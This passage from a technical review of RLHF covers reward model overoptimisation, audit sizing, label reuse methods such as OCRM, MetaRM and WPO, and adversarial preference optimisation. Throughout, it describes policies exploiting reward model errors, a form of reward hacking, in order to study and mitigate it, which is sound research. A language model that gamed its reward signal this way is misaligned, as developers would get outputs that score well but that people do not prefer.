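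### What later work confirmed and revised

The same general shape appears in methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

The effect of data now has a clearer description. Aouad and colleagues proved, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, that the achievable gain is at most

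$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Either the permitted divergence or the data sets the limit. Once the data is the limit, raising $K$ further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation, so $K$ should grow only about as fast as $\log M$. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising $K$ by about 0.7.

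The data-limit experiment used a 70-billion-parameter annotator and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve when that model's labels were noisy. The results are strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but they only weakly support the exact formula. The experiment also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and it used no human labels.

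The proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality. Fresh labels on a trained policy's answers violate that assumption, because earlier labels have already led the policy to give better answers. The limit therefore applies to a batch of labels bought in advance, and relabelling may avoid it.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

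Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and ranks them correctly. Its accuracy is perfect, but the scores provide almost no signal for training the policy, because each update depends on how far an answer's score is from the average.

Razin and colleagues call the missing quality "reward variance", meaning the variance of the scores across answers that the current policy is likely to give. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power $-1/3$, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

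To test this, they compressed their simulated annotator's scores without changing the order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. Even after they put all the models on a common scale, this model improved the policy much more slowly than reward models with 59–66% accuracy on the policy's answers. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of those imperfect models even worked better than training on the annotator's own scores. But with longer training, quality under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall. A developer therefore needs a reward model with enough variance to improve the policy quickly and enough accuracy to keep improving it for longer.

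Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. A developer who retrains the policy should measure the variance again.

Some reward model errors matter much less than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that wrong scores on answers the policy hardly ever gives have little effect. Giving a common but mediocre answer too low a score can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it. Their guarantee for rare answers is of little use in long runs, because how rare the answers must be at the start tightens exponentially with the length of training. They also designed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes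 still weak.

Public benchmarks have the same weakness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which require finding one good answer among four. Scores for 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection, which makes sense because best-of-n uses only the ranking. In PPO tests of 17 reward models, however, any benchmark score between about 50 and 69 led to a similarly good policy, as long as the reward model came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, results dropped sharply, even for top-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that among the best models, higher scores on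 the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Its reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size. But when both kinds labelled stories from a changing policy, the models that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one of these, the policy trained with a reasoning model peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end, while the other peaked at 961. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

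### A small human audit

None of these results removes the need to ask people about the current policy's answers. The audit can be small, because measuring a reward model takes far fewer labels than training one. If accuracy is $p$ on $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% interval is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Fresh comparisons | Interval at 65% accuracy | Cost at $0.50–$1 each |
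|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 points | $50–$100 |
| 400 | ±4.7 points | $200–$400 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | $500–$1,000 |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 points | $1,250–$2,500 |

The comparisons should come from different prompts, since several pairs from one prompt carry less information than the formula assumes. The intervals also apply only to the sample as a whole. If 400 comparisons are split equally among four subjects, the interval for each subject is more than nine points either way.

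Suppose the reward model scored 72% on a large set of old pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%, the developer needs about 340 fresh comparisons. Detecting a fall to 67% takes about 650, and a fall to 69% about 1,800. Detecting the smallest fall is rarely worth the money, because a fall that small could easily come from harder pairs.

To check whether harder pairs explain a larger fall, the developer can have a second person label each pair. If people agree with each other 70% of the time and the reward model agrees with them 65% of the time, most of the apparent loss is ordinary disagreement between people. The difference between these two rates has a wider interval, up to about ±6.5 points with 400 pairs and ±4.1 with 1,000.

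An audit this size is less suited to measuring calibration. With 400 pairs in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would show a calibration error of roughly 0.04 by chance.

Labellers should also compare the new policy's answers with the previous version's. If the reward score has risen but labellers prefer the new answers only about half the time, the policy is probably overoptimising, regardless of the reward model's accuracy. With 400 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that preference rate is about ±4.9 percentage points.

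A basic audit therefore takes about 1,200 labels, or 6% of a 20,000-label round: two on each of 400 new pairs and one on each of 400 comparisons between versions. It costs $600 to $1,200 at the generic price and can detect a serious failure. Detecting a moderate one takes 1,000 new pairs and 1,000 comparisons between versions, which require 3,000 labels, or 15% of a round. At $20 for an expert comparison, even the basic audit costs $24,000, so it makes sense to start with the 400 comparisons between versions and label the new pairs only if the result is disappointing.

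### What counts as evidence of adaptation

The same standard applies to any method said to keep a reward model current without new human labels. Evidence that the reward model has adapted must come from answers written by the new policy and scored by something the developer did not use in training. If GPT-4 both writes the reference answers and picks the winner, a good result may show only that the policy has learned to write like GPT-4. The standard also applies to the accuracy and calibration figures in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*.

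A reward model is easy to check on questions with known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a held-out answer key to check its reward on 25,600 of the policy's own answers per training run. The calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a simpler reward built on the same model, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy.

No such key exists for a story or for advice about sleep, so researchers usually rely on a second model, and the choice of that model can change the conclusion. The main ranking in Raychev and colleagues' study depends on a single simulated annotator, which agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. A limited follow-up with a different simulated annotator was inconclusive.

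## Retraining the reward model on labels already paid for

If an audit shows that the reward model no longer scores the policy's answers accurately, the developer can try retraining it on existing labels before buying more. The simplest way is to train on the labels from every round. A more ambitious way is to use only the original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce.

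### Pooling labels across rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of handling labels that arrive in rounds. In each of four rounds, the latest version of their 410-million-parameter policy produced two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human labellers, picked the better one. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and used it to train the policy, starting again from the supervised model. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

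The experiments compared reward models trained on the latest 1,000 labelled pairs, on all the pairs so far (4,000 by the last round), and on a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round.

Pooling all the pairs gave the highest annotator scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and the same ranking had already appeared in round two. With the first round's reward model, the average annotator score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By round four, the score stayed positive with all three approaches. Improvements shrank after the third round, and all three approaches still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

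Some of pooling's advantage must come from having four times as much data. A single round supplied only half of the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The fixed-size sample is better evidence of how useful old labels are. By round four, only a quarter of its pairs were new, yet training on it worked slightly better than training on the latest pairs alone.

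Old labels may have stayed useful because the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, so the reward model still had to score early-style answers correctly as well as later ones. Restarting also undid any overoptimisation from earlier rounds. A policy that instead continued from the previous round did not recover from overoptimisation, and its average annotator score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

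A developer could also keep the old reward models and average their scores or parameters. Neither method did better than using the newest reward model alone, although with 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores worked nearly as well as pooling the labels.

Pooling gets more out of a labelling budget, but every round in this experiment still added 1,000 new labels. Wolf and colleagues did not test buying all 4,000 labels at the start, so their results don't separate the benefit of fresh labels from the benefit of more labels.

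### Why correct labels can still give the wrong fit

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), proposed by Ackermann and colleagues, adds no labels. It treats a reward model's loss of accuracy over time as covariate shift, in which the inputs (here, the policy's answers) change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

The labels are still correct, but a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation depends on which answers are common.

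Suppose a reward model scores sleep advice as $a \cdot n$, where $n$ is the number of tips. People like extra tips up to about six and dislike them after that. The best fit has a positive $a$ on pairs of answers with one to five tips and a negative $a$ on pairs with eight to twenty, so no single value of $a$ suits both groups.

If a reward model scored answers as $an + bn^2$, the score could rise and then fall as $n$ grew, so with enough labels across the whole range the same parameters would suit both groups. Real reward models are far more flexible than either formula, but they also have to fit human preferences, which are far more complicated than a curve in the number of tips. It is an open question how much error this kind of compromise causes in a large reward model, and the size of that error limits how much OCRM can help.

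### Weighting old pairs by the new policy

The developer wants a low average loss on pairs from the new policy but has labels only on pairs from the old one. Importance weighting deals with this by multiplying each old pair's loss by how much more often the new policy would produce that pair. The weight is

$$w = \frac{p(x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

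The probabilities of the prompt and the human choice cancel because neither depends on the policy. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With unlimited data, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new pairs. Calculating the weights only requires running both policies over the old answers.

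OCRM uses these weights in a loop:

1. Sample pairs from the supervised model, buy labels for them once, and train a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 of its own answers.
3. Calculate each old pair's weight under the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value model and optimiser, and return to step 2.

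The reference policy changes because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. After reweighting, the reward model should be reliable near the current policy instead of the supervised one.

In theory, the reward model should change after every policy update, but that would take far too much computing. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by retraining it every 100,000 answers than every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect that frequent resets harm PPO because a new value model is inaccurate at first.

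### Exploding weights

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so small differences in token probabilities compound. A pair of 50-token summaries has 100 tokens. If the new policy gives each token a probability 5% higher than the old policy did, the pair's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so a pair with the higher probabilities would count about 22,000 times as much as one with the lower probabilities.

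The usual measure of the damage is effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which estimates how many equally weighted pairs would be as informative. If ten pairs out of 1,000 have a weight of 131 and the rest have a weight of 0.006, the effective sample size is about ten. The developer has paid for 1,000 labels and is using ten of them. The error guarantee in Ackermann and colleagues' proof worsens in the same way. Its limit grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 10 calls for about 100 times as many labels.

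### How much correction survives flattening

To keep the weights from becoming extreme, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to a small power, $\eta$, a technique statisticians call flattening. They used $\eta = 0.001$ in the main language model experiments. A pair whose weight has a natural logarithm of 50 should count about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as much as a pair with a weight of 1. After flattening, it counts $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, times as much.

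They also used "relative" weights, which replace the old policy's distribution in the denominator with a mixture of the old and new ones. Writing $r$ for the original weight, the two steps combine as

$$w = \left(\frac{r}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,r}\right)^{\eta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the fraction inside the brackets cannot exceed 10, so no final weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002.

| Log of original weight | Original weight | Flattened only | Flattened and relative |
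|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.051 | 1.002 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.005 | 1.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The remaining correction is mostly a small discount on pairs that the policy has moved away from. Even a pair that has become extremely unlikely loses only about 5% of its influence. Ackermann and colleagues describe no normalisation step, such as dividing every weight by the average, and normalising would not restore the correction because it changes all the weights by the same factor.

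In the earlier example, flattening raises the effective sample size from about ten to almost 1,000. But the ten most relevant pairs now count only about 1% more than the others.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 0.001 roughly corresponds to taking the average ratio per token when answers are 106 tokens long. But that average would need an exponent of about 0.009 for one answer, or 0.005 for a pair. With 0.005, a log weight of 50 would become a weight of about 1.28, which is a mild but noticeable correction.

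Flattening reduces noise but adds bias, because the weighted loss no longer matches the loss on new answers. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of these ratios across the sciences, compares overoptimisation to the error from truncating importance weights. By that comparison, heavy flattening brings back some of the overoptimisation that the correction was meant to prevent.

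### Results in simulation

Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. They sampled 278,496 pairs from each supervised model and labelled them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that simulated human annotators. Buying that many human labels would cost about $139,000 to $278,000 at the generic price, so this is a test of reusing a large dataset. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat a reference answer.

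| Task and policy | Standard training | OCRM, two reward models | OCRM, three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

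Standard training means PPO, except for the largest policy, which used GRPO. The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from one run each. The improvement is large for summaries and modest for chat. OCRM also beat Reward Learning on Policy, which retrains the reward model on machine-made labels, in every comparison the team ran. One series of summarisation runs reached 74.4% with four reward models and only 74.9% with five.

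In another test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the simulated annotator, and the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three reward models, so the gain isn't limited to one annotator. In both tests, however, the model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so neither test provides the independent check needed to show adaptation.

### What share of the gain comes from reweighting

OCRM changes several things at once, and Ackermann and colleagues tried some of them separately on summaries with Pythia 1B, using a single seed.

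| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value model and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with only the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two reward models | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference raised the win rate by 7.9 points without changing the reward model. That is 88% of OCRM's gain with two reward models and 65% of its gain with three. Everything else, including the retraining, accounts for 1.1 points with two reward models and 4.2 with three. In the main experiment, OCRM's results had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points across seeds, so a single run can't establish gains as small as these.

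Simply weakening the KL penalty also helped PPO, but less than OCRM did. The moving reference has also been useful in ProRL, where Ackermann and colleagues note it was adopted independently under the name "reference resets".

The weights may contribute little even to the remaining points. If they were responsible, strengthening them should change the win rate consistently. In a separate set of runs with two reward models, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The win rate shows no trend as the exponent rises, even though an exponent of 0.03 would turn a log weight of 50 into a weight of about 4.5.

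OCRM has not been compared with a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps everything else the same. This comparison is needed because retraining could help even without correcting for distribution shift. A second reward model trained on the same labels will make somewhat different mistakes, so the policy can no longer exploit those of the first.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give further reason for doubt. They trained a Pythia 1B policy to write summaries with a variant of GRPO and reached a win rate of 21.0%. Adding OCRM raised it to 57.6%, but training the original reward model for five passes over its labels instead of one raised it to 63.3%, with no reweighting or retraining partway through. Both improved results come from single runs. Gao and colleagues had found no benefit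 from four passes instead of one, so extra passes evidently don't always help, but they are still an obvious thing to try before anything more elaborate.

Stopping training earlier would also have closed most of the gap. The policy that finished at 21.0% had averaged 55.8% at its best point during training, so a developer who found that point with a small audit would have come close to OCRM's result.

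The same team's own method, SignCert-PO, leaves the reward model unchanged and alters the policy updates. For each answer, it calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the answer's score across the average for its prompt, which would reverse the update. It then gives less weight to answers whose update a small change would reverse. SignCert-PO reached 60.0% alone and 62.3% with OCRM.

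OCRM is cheap enough to try despite these doubts. In one comparison on eight GPUs, PPO took 549 minutes and OCRM with three reward models took 653. At Wang and colleagues' rental price, the extra computing would cost about $17, which is less than the cost of 40 human labels at the generic price. It would also be sensible to run the version with only the moving KL reference and ask people to compare the results.

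### Learning from the new policy's unlabelled answers

OCRM uses the new policy only to calculate probabilities, whereas *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses unlabelled answers from the new policy.

MetaRM is based on the observation that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt bunch together as the policy changes. At each training step, it first makes a temporary change to the reward model that spreads apart its scores for the new answers. It then computes the update that would improve this temporary model on a batch of old labelled pairs, and applies that update to the original model. Old pairs count for more when learning from them would also help separate the new answers. This is another way of weighting old labels, and it doesn't require the old policy's probabilities.

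The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and, unusually for this field, human judges. On 100 prompts per task, the judges compared each round's policy with the supervised model. The policy won 48% of harmlessness comparisons after one round and 72% after three, with ties making up much of the rest. Its win rate rose from 44% to 69% over three rounds for helpfulness, and from 54% to 77% over four for summaries. In the next round, the win rate fell by four to eight points on every task. With only 100 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so these drops could be due to chance.

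The best MetaRM policies also beat ordinary PPO, winning 67% of helpfulness comparisons and losing 5%. But Dou and colleagues don't compare them with a policy trained for the same number of rounds with an ordinary reward model, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

Spreading scores further apart does not ensure that the reward model ranks answers correctly. A model that gave much higher scores to sleep plans with invented supplement doses would separate the new answers very well. Only training on the old labels counteracts such mistakes, and those labels may include nothing relevant. Dou and colleagues found that accuracy held up, but they measured it on held-back pairs from the original dataset, which is weak evidence about new answers.

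### Weighting without the old policy

*WPO* (Weighted Preference Optimization; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to DPO. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on how likely the current policy is to produce both answers. The weight uses the average probability per token, so long answers don't drive it towards zero, and adjusts for prompts on which the policy spreads its probability over many wordings.

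The weight leaves out the old policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this makes it a correct importance weight only if the old policy was equally likely to give every answer, which no useful language model is. But leaving out these probabilities lets a developer use public datasets whose answers come from many different models, including ones whose probabilities are unavailable.

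Zhou and colleagues trained on 63,000 such pairs from UltraFeedback. A Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with the weights, and a Llama 3 model's rose from 28.2% to 33.8%. These results are averages over five runs. The weight on the rejected answer explained most of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues found less benefit in their tests, where the weighted method beat plain DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three.

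New labelled answers helped much more than reweighting old data. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Mistral model on pairs drawn from its own answers and one GPT-4-turbo answer per prompt, plain DPO reached 37.9%. The new data added 17.3 points, compared with 3.8 from reweighting. GPT-4-turbo also supplied the labels, so the larger gain doesn't measure the value of human labels. The result still suggests that reweighting is a poor substitute for judgements on current answers, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that new labelled data remains important.

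### What old labels cannot supply

OCRM needs the old policy's probability for every labelled answer. The developer can easily get this probability if they saved the old policy or recorded the probabilities when sampling from it. They cannot get it for answers that people wrote, and usually cannot get it for answers from a commercial model whose provider does not disclose probabilities. When a pooled dataset comes from several known policies, the developer could in principle use a mixture of their probabilities in the denominator, but Ackermann and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

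The more serious limit is that weighting can only emphasise judgements already in the dataset. A finite dataset can lack whole kinds of answer, even though a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero and so satisfies the mathematical condition for importance weighting.

Suppose the old policy would produce a long sleep plan with an invented supplement dose once in a million answers. A set of 20,000 pairs contains 40,000 answers, so there is about a 4% chance that it includes at least one such plan. If it includes none, reweighting the labels can't teach the reward model that people dislike these plans. If it includes one, the correct weight could be so large that a single label, which may be a mistake, would determine how the reward model scores every plan of that kind.

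## Setting up adversarial training between reward model and language model

Reference answers can teach a reward model about kinds of answers that the old labels don't cover. A developer who has a good answer to each prompt can pair it with the policy's current answer and label the reference as preferred, without asking a human to compare them. If the policy starts inventing supplement doses, for example, those answers enter the next round's training data as rejected examples.

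*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO), from a team at Tencent AI Lab, implements this idea by alternately training the reward model and the policy.

### What APO takes from earlier adversarial methods

The turn-taking comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced and tested on images. One network, the generator $G$, turns random noise $z$ into samples. Another, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that a sample is real data. They train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

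$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

APO borrows its source of negative examples from GANs, where the discriminator always trains on the generator's newest output. The discriminator's data therefore cannot become outdated as old preference pairs do. Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier method that trains against a fixed noise distribution, where learning slows dramatically once the model is even roughly right about a few variables. They also warned that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator can collapse onto a few outputs, which resembles what happens to a policy trained too long against an unchanged reward model.

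A discriminator outputs a probability, whereas a reward model outputs a score with no fixed range. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, had already made that change for images. Their scoring function $f$ maximises the gap between the average score of real data and the average score of generated data:

$$\max_{\|f\|_L \le K}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))].$$

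The condition under the "max" limits how steeply $f$ can change between similar inputs. Under this limit, the largest possible gap is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This distance gives the generator a useful signal even when the two distributions don't overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line shifted sideways by $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks as the lines approach each other, whereas the measure behind ordinary GANs stays at $\log 2$ until the lines coincide and so gives the generator no signal for moving closer.

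APO keeps the difference between average scores but drops the limit on how steeply scores can change, so its objective is not strictly a Wasserstein distance. Without a limit, a reward model could multiply all its scores by ten and widen the gap tenfold without changing how it ranks any pair. APO therefore needs another constraint on the reward model.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) used reinforcement learning to train a policy in a simulated physical environment from an expert's demonstrations, with a discriminator supplying the reward. In APO, reference answers take the place of the expert. Ho and Ermon also proved that if the learned reward can be any function, the resulting policy reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. If the reward is restricted to a smaller class, the aim becomes to do better than the expert on every reward function in that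 class.

Adversarial training is also harder for text because gradients cannot pass directly from the discriminator to the generator through discrete tokens. Early text GANs used reinforcement learning instead, but their updates were very noisy and several evaluations found them worse than plain imitation. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) got better results with pretrained language models, PPO and a different discriminator. Its discriminator scores a real text and a generated text for the same prompt, then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A softmax over two scores is the sigmoid of their difference, so the discriminator's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the real text as the winner. Human judges preferred TextGAIL's story endings to those of an imitation-trained model by 60.5% to 23.4%, but had no significant preference on tasks without a prompt. This is mildly encouraging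 for APO, which always compares answers to the same prompt.

### The objective and its two constraints

APO combines these pieces in the objective

$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{gold}}}[r(x,y)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})<\eta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r)<\eta_2.$$

$P_{\text{gold}}$ is the distribution of reference answers, $P$ is the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and $Q_r$ is the reward model's Bradley–Terry prediction of that probability. $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ limit how far each model can move.

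The policy is trained as in ordinary RLHF. It can raise only its own average score, because its answers don't affect the reference answers' scores, and the first constraint replaces the usual KL penalty. The reward model is trained to lower the policy's average score relative to the reference answers' average. The second constraint, which GAIL lacks, requires the reward model to keep predicting people's choices accurately.

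Ho and Ermon's result helps to explain what the second constraint does. A policy that copied the reference answers would have a gap of zero under every reward function, so in an ideal version of the game the best policy has a gap no worse than zero under any function the constraint allows. If one of these functions truly describes people's preferences, people will find this policy's answers at least as good as the reference answers on average, and possibly better. Without the constraint, copying is the only solution. If the constraint allows only one reward function, the game becomes RLHF with a fixed reward model.

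In practice, a developer can check the constraint only on the human-labelled pairs already collected. Almost any reward function satisfies it on kinds of answers that those pairs don't include, so for those answers APO comes close to simply imitating the reference answers.

### From the objective to a loss

When the reward model trains, the policy stays fixed. For each prompt $x$ with a reference answer $y_g$, the developer samples an answer $y_s$ from the policy. The difference between two averages then becomes an average over pairs:

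$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_g)-r(x,y_s)\big].$$

This quantity can grow without limit. To make training more stable, APO replaces it with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same difference. The raw difference has the same gradient however far apart the two scores already are. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient's magnitude is 0.18 at a gap of 1.5 and less than 0.01 at a gap of 5, so training does little to exaggerate a difference the reward model has already learned.

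The second constraint becomes a penalty with weight $\beta_2$. Expanding the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_r].$$

The first term depends only on people's preferences, so training the reward model cannot change it. The second, estimated on old human pairs with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, is the familiar Bradley–Terry loss. The complete loss is therefore

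$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_g)-r(x,y_s))\big]}_{\text{reference answers against policy samples}} + \beta_2\,\underbrace{\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]\Big)}_{\text{old human pairs}}.$$

APO reuses labels in the second term. This term uses the same loss and the same kind of data as ordinary reward model training, and APO includes it in every round without any new human judgement.

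The second term also keeps the scores in line with human preferences. A reward model could satisfy the first term by detecting any difference between the reference answers and the policy's, including phrasing or formatting. Such a model would do badly on the old pairs, where people chose between two answers that were not reference answers. When the team removed the second term, the reward model became too inaccurate to use for training a policy.

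### The procedure

The experiments in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, of which about 86,000 remained after cleaning. The steps below use those numbers.

1. Split the data at random into 20,000 prompts for the reward model and 66,000 for the policy. Keep the human preference pairs for the first group. The policy uses only the prompts from the second.
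2. Collect one reference answer for each of the 20,000 reward model prompts. This happens only once.
3. Sample four answers from the current policy to each of those 20,000 prompts, and pair each one with the reference answer. This gives 80,000 pairs.
4. Train the reward model on these pairs and the 20,000 human pairs, using the combined loss.
5. Sample four answers from the policy to each of its own 66,000 prompts, and score them with the new reward model.
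6. Update the policy on the scored answers.
7. Go back to step 3.

Splitting the prompts ensures the reward model never scores answers to prompts whose reference answers it has trained on. Without the split, it could recognise a memorised answer instead of judging a new one.

In step 2, the team asked GPT-4 for the reference answers, but about 5,000 requests failed because the conversations broke OpenAI's content rules. The team filled these gaps with stock refusals picked at random from a short list. GPT-4 also answered many prompts with a bare refusal, so the team asked it "why?" to get an explanation. Another 1,700 prompts still had no reply, and for those the team used the better answer from the original human pair. As a result, some reference answers were no better than the old data, and others repeated the same few sentences, which a reward model can easily learn to recognise.

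Each pair in step 3 compares a policy answer with the reference answer, so training on these pairs pushes down the scores of all four policy answers relative to the reference but never compares them with each other. Step 5, however, requires picking the best of four policy answers. The reward model can only rank them using what it learned about features of reference answers and from the old human pairs.

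### Choosing how to update each side

PPO is the natural way to update the policy, but the team found it too slow for the compute they had, so they used rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO instead. These methods use only the order of the scores, so an overconfident reward model doesn't affect their results as long as its ranking is right. PPO also uses the size of the scores, so a developer who switches to it should check calibration first, especially because APO's reward models had somewhat higher calibration error than the baseline.

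How the first constraint is enforced also depends on the method. DPO's loss limits how far the policy moves, but rejection sampling and RRHF have no such built-in limit and must rely on small updates. The team lowered the policy's learning rate each round, from $5\times10^{-6}$ in the first to $9\times10^{-7}$ in the third.

The reward model can start each round from the original pretrained model or continue from the previous round's version. The main version of APO restarts from LLaMA-7B each round and makes one pass over the data. Continuing preserves what the reward model learned about earlier policies' mistakes, but it also means more passes over the same reference answers and human pairs, which encourages memorisation. In the experiments, continuing raised calibration error and failed to improve the policy in the third round. A developer could get some of the benefit without the repeated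 passes by restarting from the pretrained model and adding a sample of earlier rounds' policy answers to the new pairs, although APO does not include this step.

The policy and reward model also alternate far less often than the two networks in a GAN. Arjovsky and colleagues updated their scoring function five times for every generator update. In APO, the policy trains on all 66,000 prompts before the reward model changes. This keeps the procedure simple, but it gives the policy plenty of time within a round to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

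### One prompt over two rounds

"How can I improve my sleep quality?" could be one of the 20,000 prompts. Its reference answer would be a short paragraph recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine after lunch, a dark room, and seeing a doctor if the trouble lasts more than a month.

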